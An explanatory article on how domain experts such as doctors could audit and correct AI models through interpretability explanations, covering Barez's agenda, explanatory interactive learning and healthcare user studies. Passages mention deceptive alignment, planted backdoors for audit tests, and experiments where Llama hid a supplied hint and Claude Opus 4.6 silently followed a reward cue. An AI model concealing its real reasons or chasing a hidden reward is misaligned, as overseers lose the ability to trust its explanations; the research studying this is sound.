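# How domain experts can question, audit and correct AI models through explanations

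## What it means for a domain expert to audit and correct a model

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained model produces its outputs, and its findings are mostly written in the vocabulary of people who build models. In a smaller line of work, researchers study whether domain experts could use these findings directly. Domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers and fraud analysts, are skilled in the field where the model is used but not in machine learning. An expert would question a model about one of its decisions, get an answer in the terms of their profession, judge whether the reasoning is sound, and order a specific repair if it is not. Auditing here means looking for faults in how a model arrives at its outputs, and correcting means changing the model so that a fault does not come back.

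*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) is the fullest statement of the idea so far. It is a research agenda, dated 8 January 2026, by Fazl Barez, who leads a research group at the University of Oxford. It proposes a system but contains no results.

### A patient of 72

In the agenda's main example, a general practitioner (GP) asks an AI model whether a 72-year-old patient with strong vital signs and a localised condition should have surgery. The model advises against it, and the GP asks why. In the answer Barez imagines, age was the primary factor. It triggered associations between age and risk that the model had learned in training, which raised the estimated risk of an operation, and the clinical signs counted for less. From this explanation, the GP can see that the model is counting age too heavily, because the clinical picture clearly favours surgery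 for this patient, and tells the system to fix it.

Correcting a language model could mean changing its weights or its activations. The model is a large network of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes while handling one input, so they differ from one patient's record to the next. The influence of age on this patient's recommendation shows up in the activations, but the underlying tendency is stored in the weights and will also affect the next patient who is 72.

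A doctor can't interpret either kind of number directly. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that people can match to a concept such as old age or surgical risk. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Barez acknowledges that people still can't make sense of some of these features.

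Models can already be corrected by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting means adding an instruction to the model's input, for instance to assess fit elderly patients by their clinical signs. It doesn't change the model's weights and works only while the instruction is there. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples, but someone has to assemble those examples, and the training can also change behaviour that should have stayed the same. Barez wants a correction that lasts like fine-tuning, changes little beyond the parts of the network that produced the error, and can be made through a conversation with the GP.

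He chose medical examples because readers can follow them. He writes that his primary applications are in AI safety, and his experts include judges and safety engineers.

### The proposed loop

The system has three components. The target model is the one the GP uses, and the system modifies it when it needs correcting. The activation decoder, which Barez calls the investigator model, is a language model trained to answer questions about the target model's activations. The interpretability agent, also a language model, turns the GP's requests into calls to analysis and editing tools, including the decoder. The GP interacts with the system in ordinary clinical language.

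The loop starts with the question "Why did you recommend against surgery?", which the agent has to turn into hypotheses about the network. Barez lists four for this case. Age may have lowered the model's support for surgery directly. It may have done so indirectly, by activating a general representation of risk. It may have activated what the model learned in training about how elderly patients fare in surgery. Or age, symptoms and history may have acted together. The right repair depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "patient age 72". It might detect age, risk factors, or just numbers above 50. If it detects risk factors, removing it to correct an age bias also removes sound risk assessment.

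The next step is localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that caused a given output. The agent would look for the components that made this recommendation depend on age, not just neurons related to age in general. It would trace how information flows through the network for this patient's record, break the activations into features, and disable the candidates to see whether the recommendation changes. It would rule out any component that is active but doesn't affect the recommendation.

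The system still has to test what the remaining components do. It invents young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few, because the hypotheses predict different responses to them, and discards any hypothesis that predicts the wrong response.

The GP gets an explanation only after that. A GP can't use a statement that two numbered neurons in layer 15 are responsible, so the system matches each component to a concept and each concept to a clinical term, then arranges the terms in a causal account with the most influential factor at the top. The account should be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation sounds right to its reader but may not be faithful. If an explanation makes a GP trust a wrong answer, Barez counts it as a failure. His main measure is the error detection rate, the share of a model's wrong outputs that experts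 identify as wrong.

The GP's reply, "Fix the age bias", does not specify how to correct the model. The agent could suppress the age-related neurons, weaken their connections to the decision, erase the learned link between age and risk, or fine-tune on cases where age should not decide the outcome. It could also steer the model by changing activations while it runs, leaving the weights as they are. Suppressing every age-related neuron would also remove legitimate reasoning about age, and the GP has not said how much influence is too much, so Barez says the agent should ask. The agent then tries the candidate corrections on held-out cases and compares their fix rates (the share of unseen cases of the fault that each corrects) and their side effects (unintended changes in behaviour). The GP sees the chosen correction and its predicted consequences, and approves it before it becomes permanent.

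The system then verifies the correction by testing the model on varied patients and on broad benchmarks. It also checks whether the same fault remains in another form, since a model that no longer uses "age" might use date of birth instead. A failed check should indicate which earlier step went wrong. If the fault persists, localisation probably missed a component. If other abilities suffer, the system probably misinterpreted what a component does.

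The plan's way of verifying edits looks weak. In a variant of the surgery case, the GP objects to the influence of hair colour. The system edits the target model's weights so that the activation decoder outputs "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision, then verifies the edit by putting the same question to the same decoder. An edit that changed the decoder's answer without removing the influence of hair colour would pass this check, so any real assurance has to come from the tests of the model's recommendations.

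After verification, the system keeps checking the model for hallucinations (confident false statements), because edits can make them more frequent. It also checks whether hostile prompts or a little more fine-tuning bring back the behaviour that was corrected.

A difficulty throughout the design is that the GP knows about one patient, but the edit applies to every later one. Barez presents this as a strength. In another of his examples, a GP corrects an assumption about iron deficiency and improves the model for all future patients from the same group. That holds if the GP is right about the group, but a third example in the agenda shows how easily someone could be wrong. A patient has a cough, is out of breath and has just taken a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, Barez treats jet lag as the more rational diagnosis, and the system offers to steer the model towards jet lag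 for similar queries. The example doesn't mention that breathlessness after a long flight is also a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs. Most doctors would think of this, but one who didn't could build the oversight into the model.

Barez warns that experts are scarce and sometimes disagree, that corrections may interact as they accumulate, and that a model may take on the blind spots of its experts if the same people correct it for long enough. He adds that the full sequence of steps may require too much computation for live conversation with the largest models.

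### Explaining and acting

Many existing tools explain a model but do not correct it. Barez calls two recent kinds of activation decoder, Predictive Concept Decoders and Activation Oracles, "read-only" because they extract information from a model without changing it. That term fits how researchers use the decoders better than it fits what the technique allows, since Barez himself plans to work backwards through a decoder of the same family to compute changes to the weights. He treats the existing decoders as possible building blocks for his system.

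Barez disagrees more deeply about what such a tool should do well. Developers train decoders to answer questions about a model correctly, and more training data makes them better at it. Barez thinks a decoder could meet that standard but still produce explanations that sound right without helping anyone catch a mistake. He would judge the tool by whether experts find errors with it and whether their repairs work, and he accepts some loss of generality in return. He also holds that a successful repair shows that the explanation behind it was right, which is a stronger claim and needs its own defence.

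Barez writes that current interpretability is "by ML researchers, for ML researchers", and recent work supports this. *DECODE* (2026), for example, describes a tool for finding faults in the automatic labelling of sparse autoencoder features, along with case studies in which three "domain experts" used it. All three had research experience in interpretability. They were sensible testers for a tool aimed at researchers, but the case studies don't show whether anyone outside the field could use what the tool produces.

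Findings also seldom lead to a changed model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of how other researchers use interpretability papers. They cite the papers mostly for their ideas, and usually do not credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

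### What "actionable" means

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it yields insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". They define an action as a decision that a person makes in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. Under this demanding condition, even an accurate explanation enables no action if the GP would have overridden the model anyway after looking at the patient's chart.

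Actionability comes in degrees, and the paper measures it along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers spell out the action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" up to an exact specification. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action does some good outside interpretability itself. Methods that edit stored facts by changing chosen weights rank high on both. Barez's agenda, on this scale, is concrete and unvalidated. (He is also one of the paper's authors, so the paper is not independent support for his agenda.)

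Different people can act on different things, and Orgad and colleagues sort them by audience:

| Audience | What they might do with a finding | What they need from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
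| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations tied to features of their domain |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A high-level rationale in human terms; interface controls over behaviour |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

In the third row, the GP has less power to correct the model than Barez proposes. Orgad and colleagues leave changes to the model mainly to developers and researchers with access to its internals. A clinician decides what to do with the output and may complain about a bad explanation, which can alert engineers to a fault. In his proposal's largest departure from current practice, Barez would replace the engineers in this role with an interpretability agent, so that the clinician's complaint directly triggers a repair.

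Some researchers doubt that interpretability research should be judged by its usefulness. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's objection in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, was responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post in which Neel Nanda and colleagues urge researchers to check their progress against concrete proxy tasks. Bau gives the example of the glassmakers of Murano, who by 1600 were grinding their fine glass into spectacles, a very valuable use. In 1609 Galileo made lenses from the same glass, built a telescope, and impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting ships long before the naked eye could. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that nobody can tell in advance which questions will prove valuable, so some researchers should follow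 the ones that interest them.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree. They claim only that the field will have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings make possible, and they do not expect every project to be immediately useful. One of their own examples supports Bau's case. The methods for editing stored facts grew partly out of a study that recommended no action and only found that certain layers of a network work like a memory it can look things up in.

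The two sides are closer than they first appear. The pragmatic post allows for exploratory projects if a proxy task validates their results. Bau sorts his laboratory's aims into three groups and ranks empowering humans above the pure science he is defending, adding that the field does too little to empower them. But his example is research that teaches people things AI systems have learned and no human knew, whereas in Barez's loop the doctor's knowledge goes into the model.

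### Two meanings of "without access to internals"

Barez's GP does not need to understand how the model works inside, but the system does need access to its internals. The agent and its tools read the activations and rewrite the weights, so whoever runs the system must have the weights. Orgad and colleagues call this the open-weights assumption and note that most interpretability methods share it. They also point out that worry about the most powerful models motivates much of the research, yet the developers of those models often do not release the weights.

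For a closed commercial model, this means that only the developer, or an outside party to whom the developer grants access, can run the loop. A hospital that pays to send queries to such a model could not run the loop. A willing developer would also have to decide whose copy of the model a correction should change. Barez imagines twenty experts who each improve their own instance and later pool their records of the faults they found. A company that serves one model to all its customers would have to maintain separate versions or decide which doctors' corrections reach everyone.

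In the other meaning, nobody in the loop has the weights, and the system works from inputs and outputs alone. This is possible with any model that accepts queries. An auditor could resubmit the surgery patient's record with the age changed from 72 to 52. If the advice flips, age made the difference. The test does not show whether age acted directly or through a general representation of risk, and the proposed repair depends on which it was. Localisation, steering and direct edits to the weights are impossible, which leaves prompts, output filters and, where the vendor offers it, fine-tuning as a service. Barez regards prompts as temporary and easy to override.

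Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal.

However, access to a model's internals may add less than its advocates assume. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues observe in *Pando* that many evaluations of tools that read internals never check whether prompting alone would have uncovered the same behaviour. An apparent gain from reading activations may therefore come from asking the model good questions. If so, outsiders auditing a closed model lose less than it seems, but correcting a model through a targeted change to its weights still requires access to them.

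### How far the proposal has got

The sentence "We evaluate the framework on three safety applications" in the agenda's abstract could mislead a quick reader, because those applications appear later in the text under future research directions, with methods but no findings. Barez describes the whole as "not a finished system", and the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *How can we automate Interpretability*, still describes a proposal. Foresight Institute's page for a funded project based on the agenda, *An Automated Interpretability-Driven System for Model Auditing and Control* (2026), is in the future tense: "We will build an agentic interpretability system". Neither Barez's group nor this project appears to have published a working system or results since.

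Other groups have built some parts of this loop. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designs experiments and refines hypotheses about what a network's components do. On six tasks from earlier research, its explanations looked competitive with those of human experts, although the team concluded that comparing an agent's explanations with published ones has serious limits as a test. The agent covers the investigative half of the loop by answering researchers' questions about components, but the study did not have it repair anything at a doctor's request.

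Barez proposes testing the complete loop by deliberately planting faults in models, so that audits can be scored against known answers. The faults would include backdoors (hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour), false facts, demographic biases, and written reasoning that does not match the computation behind the answer. Experts would look for the faults using the system's explanations, and their results would be compared with those of experts who saw only the model's outputs or its own written reasoning. He cautions that people in such studies may report satisfaction with explanations that did not help them, which is a reason to count the errors they catch. The tests on biased models come closest to the surgery case, because an expert would question the model, recognise the bad assumption, order the correction and check whether it held. The agenda lists these tests as "to be developed".

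## Correcting a model by marking its explanation as wrong

A simpler version of Barez's loop has worked for more than a decade. A program shows a prediction and the parts of the input that counted most towards it. The user marks the parts that should not have counted, such as a word or a patient's age, and the program updates the model to rely on them less. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, named this approach explanatory interactive learning. It skips localisation because training adjusts whichever weights made the model depend on the marked parts.

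The approach asks users for reasons because a corrected answer alone doesn't reveal them. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of Alice, an engineer whose email program sorts her messages into folders. She wants a message from her colleague Bob to go into the sports folder if it mentions hockey and into the project folder if it is about their work. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, the move doesn't show whether her reason was the topic or the sender. Similarly, when a GP overrules a model on one 72-year-old, the correction records that this patient should have surgery, but not that the model gave too much weight to age.

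### Changing the weight of a word

Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype, EluciDebug, that lets someone like Alice correct the reason directly. It is based on explanatory debugging, which *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning.

EluciDebug looks like an email program with one folder per topic. Its classifier is a multinomial naive Bayes model, which scores each folder *c* for a message *d* like this:

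$$\Pr(c \mid d) \;\propto\; \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

Here Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of the training messages, Pr(*w<sub>n</sub>* | *c*) is how probable word *n* is in that folder, and *f<sub>n</sub>* is how many times the word occurs in the new message. Suppose "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, is three times as probable in hockey messages as in baseball messages. Two occurrences in a message then multiply the odds in favour of hockey by nine.

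The explanation displays these same quantities. In a word cloud, each word's size depends on its ratio between the two folders, and its colour shows which folder it makes more likely. A bar chart shows the size of each folder. Users can add words, remove them, or change how much they count. The model uses these changes when it calculates the word's probability, so the predictions and the explanation update immediately.

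Kulesza and colleagues chose a simple classifier because they wanted explanations that were sound (everything in them is true of the model) and complete (they leave out nothing important) without overwhelming the user. They note that explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree would describe a different model. They also wanted every correction to be easy to undo, because users sometimes make a model worse. Teso and colleagues found no general method that meets all these principles at once.

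In an experiment, participants who used EluciDebug understood the system 52% better than those who used a conventional system without explanations, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The researchers chose text classification partly because they could test it on topics many people know about, such as popular sports. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary users can correct a transparent model through its explanations, but weaker evidence that specialists can correct a model whose workings nobody can display in full.

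### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting designed their method, CAIPI, to work with any classifier. It gets its explanations from a tool called LIME, which makes many altered versions of a single input, for instance by removing words from a document or patches from an image. LIME records how the model's prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The words or patches with the largest weights in that linear model are the explanation.

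CAIPI starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. In each round, it picks an informative case to label, typically one with an uncertain prediction, and shows the user the model's prediction and the explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation contains something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part.

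CAIPI turns each mark into new training examples. It copies the case several times, keeps the label, and changes only the marked part, using a random value, another possible value, or a value from another case with the same label. Then it retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. Suppose a model correctly recommends surgery for a 45-year-old patient, but mainly because she is young. The GP marks age as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of her record with ages of 30, 60 and 80, all labelled "surgery". Age no longer helps the model get these cases right, so it has to rely on other features.

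If the GP marks age as irrelevant but it does matter a little for this operation, "surgery" may be the wrong label for the 80-year-old copy, in which case the GP has taught the model a new mistake. CAIPI also can't use the GP's account of exactly what was wrong with the reasoning in Barez's original example. The recommendation itself was wrong there, and in such cases CAIPI takes only the right answer as input.

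Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples by planting a misleading clue in a set of images. They added a grey patch to a random corner of each of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The patch's shade depended on the type of garment in the training images but was random in the test images, so a network that had learned to rely on it would do badly on the test.

| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
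|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty (the method of Ross and colleagues) | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first counterexample for each image. Using five per image instead of three helps very little, and it makes the training set six times its original size. Training accuracy falls as test accuracy rises, because the network can no longer rely on a shortcut that worked well on the training images.

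Counterexamples don't help every kind of model. In another test, the labels fitted two different rules equally well, and the corrections were meant to push the model towards one of them. This worked for a classifier that favours rules with few inputs, but had little effect on a similar classifier without that preference, which could keep using both rules at once.

Teso and Kersting simulated the users who made these corrections and assumed that each user marked every irrelevant part and nothing else. They acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or mistaken and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in that case.

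The paper does include a small study with people, but it measured trust. Seventeen undergraduates on a deep learning course watched three sessions in which a program learned to classify tiny black-and-white images. In every session, the program made the same predictions, which were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. The number rose to 11 when they saw explanations that settled on the right pixels, and fell to 2 when the explanations never did. So the students used explanations to judge a program whose latest answers were correct. However, they had been told the correct rule beforehand and each image had only nine pixels, so it is harder to say whether experts would notice bad reasoning in realistic cases.

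### Penalising the wrong reasons

The method in the last row of the table, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), puts the user's marks directly into the quantity that training minimises. It uses input gradients as explanations, which measure how much the model's output would change if one input changed slightly.

The user's marks form a table *A*, in which *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if input *d* should not matter for case *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

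$$L=\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if class *k* is the correct answer for case *n*, *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to that class, and the *θ<sub>i</sub>* are the model's weights. The first term rewards right answers. The last is a standard penalty on large weights. The middle term is the new one: it adds up the model's log-probabilities over all classes, takes the gradient at each marked input, and squares it. The numbers *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set how much the penalties count.

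A model with two inputs shows what the middle term does. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> describe the clinical picture and *x*<sub>2</sub> the patient's age, and let a logistic model compute the probability *p* that the patient should not have surgery:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

With two classes, the sum of the log-probabilities is log *p* + log(1 − *p*). As age increases, the first term changes at the rate *w*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) and the second at the rate −*w*<sub>2</sub>*p*, so the gradient is *w*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*p*). If the weight on age is 2 and the model is 90% sure that the patient should not have surgery, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.6. The penalty for this patient is the square of the gradient, 2.56, multiplied by *λ*<sub>1</sub>.

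Training can reduce this penalty as the GP intended, by shrinking the weight on age. Halving the weight while *p* stays at 0.9 lowers the penalty to 0.64, and removing age altogether lowers it to zero. But leaving the weight at 2 and lowering the model's confidence to 70% also gives 0.64. At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weight on age, even though that is where a small change in age moves the probability most. In this example, the probability changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of age there, compared with 0.18 at *p* = 0.9.

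In practice the first term limits the problem, because it penalises a model that answers 50% for every marked patient. But Ross and colleagues found that if *λ*<sub>1</sub> is far too large, the model does no better than random guessing. They also tried penalising only the log-probability of the predicted class. In the example, that version gives a penalty of 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.04 at *p* = 0.9, so it is weak for confident predictions, where the original is strong. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments, though the original, which sums over classes, was slightly more stable.

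The logistic model is also too simple in that it has a single weight for age, so marking age as irrelevant for one patient changes how the model treats every patient. In a neural network, the gradient differs from case to case, so the user can mark age as irrelevant for some patients but not others.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a planted fault, which Teso and Kersting later copied for their clothing pictures. A small network reached 96% accuracy on ordinary test digits. When a grey patch in the corner revealed the correct digit during training, the network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in a test with random patches. After the researchers marked the patches in the training images, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained on ordinary digits. In a second experiment, they added four measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast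 tumours so that the flower measurements predicted the diagnosis. Average accuracy was 92%, but it dropped to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test. Networks trained with these measurements marked as irrelevant did almost equally well with and without them.

The researchers had planted these faults themselves, so they knew where to put the marks. A real expert has to find the fault first, and may have to mark it many times. On a dataset of small coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed to mark about 1,000 examples, 5% of the total, before the network switched from one rule to another. They reduced this to 50 by including marked examples in every training batch.

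They also point out that the whole approach is harder to tune when the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Developers normally choose a setting such as *λ*<sub>1</sub> by checking which value gives the best accuracy on held-out data, and here that check favours the faulty model. Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring held-out accuracy in such cases and choosing *λ*<sub>1</sub> so that the first two terms are of similar size.

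When nobody knows in advance which reasons are wrong, they propose training several models in turn. Each new model is penalized for using the inputs that mattered most to the previous ones, and an expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits, the second model no longer depended on the patches and matched the accuracy of a network trained without them, although some later models went back to using the patches. This approach would be much less work for a doctor than marking hundreds of cases.

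### Tests with domain experts

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied explanatory interactive learning to plant research. They argue that domain experts need to be involved because recognising a misleading predictor requires knowledge of the field.

The largest tests with domain experts come from healthcare. In *EXMOS* (2024), Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues gave healthcare workers explanations of a model that predicts diabetes and let them edit its training data. The workers could drop an input variable or set upper and lower limits on its values. They could also select problems the system had found in the data and have it correct them automatically. The system then retrained the model and updated the explanations. Like CAIPI, EXMOS corrects a model by changing its training data, but the workers don't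 mark individual explanations as wrong.

The dataset held the records of 768 women and had obvious defects, including many variables with implausible numbers of zeros. The model started with a test accuracy of 80%. The 70 participants in the quantitative study included nurses, paramedics and trainees with experience of diabetes care. They had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as they could. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three dashboards. The first showed the training data's distributions and quality problems, the second showed the model's most important variables and main decision rules, and the third combined the two.

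People with the combined dashboard produced significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups, and 88.8% of them improved on the starting accuracy. They also found the task more demanding. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data dashboard group and 40% of the model dashboard group improved the model, but these figures may have been swapped. The data group had 25 members and the model group 27, and 59.25% is 16 out of 27, while 40% is 10 out of 25. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant.

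The study has two larger limitations. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study can compare dashboards but can't show that people do better with explanations than without them. Participants also tuned the model against the test accuracy on their screens, trying several versions and keeping the best, so some of the improvement may be luck. Ross and colleagues advise against trusting accuracy as a guide when the test data shares the defects of the training data, as it may have here.

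Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers help explain why a list of important variables was not enough. Sixteen found explanations of the model insufficient on their own and hard to act on, and tended to rely on their own knowledge of which variables matter. One said that some endocrinologists might consider insulin important for the prediction, but nurses don't. Another saw the accuracy rise after a change and could not tell why. Some worried about making the model worse and wanted colleagues to approve changes first.

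Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) followed up with *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, which compared manual and automatic correction of the data. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, and gave half of them each method for ten minutes. Of those who edited the data by hand, 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those who chose automatic corrections. Manual editing took many more clicks, but 71% of manual changes raised accuracy, compared with 51% of automatic ones.

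This is the best evidence here that domain experts help when they have direct control. But nearly three in ten manual changes failed to improve the model, and one participant thought the risk of incorrect changes to medical data was too great. Participants' trust in the system was also unrelated to the accuracy of their corrected model. An expert may therefore be confident in a repair that is wrong, so someone has to test the repaired model separately.

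*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports that 174 participants evaluated the system, which is the total for the two EXMOS studies and the follow-up. It also reports, without giving figures, that people with more healthcare experience were more confident and more effective at manual editing. In all three studies, the model was a small classifier working on a table of eight medical variables that already had names a nurse would understand.

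### Where marking breaks down

Ross and colleagues warn that users may find it hard to specify which inputs to mark as irrelevant when the individual inputs mean nothing to them, as with pixels. A radiologist could mark a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray because it occupies a definite area, but frailty has no such area, and a model might infer it from bone density, posture and muscle together. Words are easier to interpret than pixels, but marking "elderly" as irrelevant doesn't stop the model from relying on "pensioner". Concept layers are one attempt to let experts correct the idea itself.

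The three methods for correcting explanations also limit what an expert can express. EluciDebug lets users raise or lower a word's importance, but with CAIPI and the gradient penalty, the expert can only mark something as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues recall a 2015 model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model had learned to associate it with lower risk because hospitals had given asthma patients better care. A doctor who marked asthma as irrelevant would remove this dangerous association but could not tell the model that asthma should raise the risk. Ross and colleagues mention constraints on the direction of an effect only as a possible extension. The GP's complaint about age is even harder to address, because she wants the model to keep using age but give it less weight.

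Users can also correct only what the explanation shows them. In the experiment with iris flowers, LIME identified only one important input, a tumour measurement. The network lost 11 percentage points of accuracy without the flowers, so they clearly mattered, but a user who relied on LIME would have seen nothing to mark as wrong. Input gradients did reveal the flowers, but gradients can be close to zero when the model is very sure of its answer, even if the input was decisive. Early in training, explanations may be arbitrarily bad because the model has not learned much yet. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of the CAIPI paper, Teso and Kersting (2018) warn that such explanations can confuse users and suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

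Finally, marking an explanation as wrong changes nothing until someone retrains the model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes how the user's feedback in the Ross method reaches the model during optimisation. EluciDebug avoids this delay only because a naive Bayes classifier is simple to update. Retraining took little compute for Ross and colleagues, whose network had two hidden layers with 50 and 30 units. For a large language model, each round of corrections would require more fine-tuning, with the risk of side effects that Barez wants to avoid. CAIPI has a practical advantage over the gradient penalty, which requires access to the network itself. CAIPI needs no access to weights or activations, so a hospital could in principle send its counterexamples to a vendor that offers fine-tuning as a service.

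Language models might remove the need for marks, since users can explain their objections in ordinary sentences. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses this possibility and notes that users could introduce criteria new to the system. It identifies the main challenge as getting these explanations into the system's memory and learning process. When a GP writes that age should count for less in a patient this fit, she names a concept (age), a direction (less) and a condition (fitness). The older methods learn from whether a mark is present, and someone still has to turn her sentence into a change in the model.

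## How an expert's question becomes a tested claim about the model

A GP can ask a language model why it advised against surgery, but the model generates its fluent clinical answer in the same way as the rest of its text, and the answer may not describe the computation behind the recommendation. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez cites evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful, meaning that they do not describe this computation. A 2025 paper he wrote with several colleagues argues that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation at all.

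In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for prime numbers it had not memorised, such as the 9,973rd. When they put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", the model answered correctly. When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to describe a clever trick of its own and leave out the hint. Calling the hint top secret may have encouraged this.

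*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which involved no such secrecy. The researchers asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and included in its background instructions a line of code showing that even numbers earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number when that line was removed, but with the line present it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers note that this behaviour is sensitive to the exact prompt.

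In both experiments, the researchers knew the real reason for the answer because they had supplied it. A GP who reads that the model "weighed the overall surgical risk" can't tell whether it did, so the explanation has to come from investigating the network.

### Testing two hypotheses about one patient

Suppose the interpretability agent has found a feature that is strongly active on the 72-year-old's record, and two hypotheses about it remain. The age hypothesis is that the feature represents old age and counts directly against surgery. The risk hypothesis is that it represents surgical risk in general, and that old age is one of several things that activate it.

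Both hypotheses predict a strong activation for this patient, but they differ on others. A 40-year-old with heart disease and diabetes should leave the feature inactive on the age hypothesis but activate it on the risk hypothesis. The agent therefore writes a batch of records for each combination of age and risk, runs them through the model, and averages the feature's activation. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

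| | Few other risk factors | Many other risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Aged 72 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

The 6.1 for young patients with many risk factors rules out the age hypothesis. The 5.4 for old patients with few risk factors shows that age alone can activate the feature, so the feature doesn't just respond to other diagnoses. If only the 8.7 for old patients with many risk factors had been high, neither hypothesis would fit, and the agent would have to consider whether the feature responds to patients who are both old and high-risk. Barez wants the system to look for such combinations when single concepts fail.

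The agent has identified what activates the feature but still has to test whether the recommendation depends on it. It sets the feature to zero, which researchers call ablation, and runs the model on the same records again. Suppose that, among patients with few other risk factors, the model originally advised against surgery for 5% of the 40-year-olds and 60% of the 72-year-olds. With the feature disabled, the figures are 5% and 12%. The gap between the age groups shrinks from 55 percentage points to 7, so most of age's influence on the recommendation passes through the risk feature and a little takes another route.

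If the feature is rarely zero on such records, the change in the output could be partly an artefact. Activation patching avoids this by swapping in a realistic value. The agent changes the patient's age to 40, runs the model on that version of the record, and saves the feature's activation. Then it inserts the saved activation while the model processes the original record. If the advice changes to surgery, the feature carried the influence of age for this patient.

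The repair here should weaken the link from age to the risk feature and leave the feature itself unchanged, because permanently disabling it would also remove sound risk assessment.

Barez proposes to score this stage on artificial examples with a known mechanism. He would check whether the agent's hypotheses include the true one, how many hypotheses the agent tests before finding it, and whether the agent identifies the right level of abstraction (age, risk, or just large numbers).

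### Finding the components

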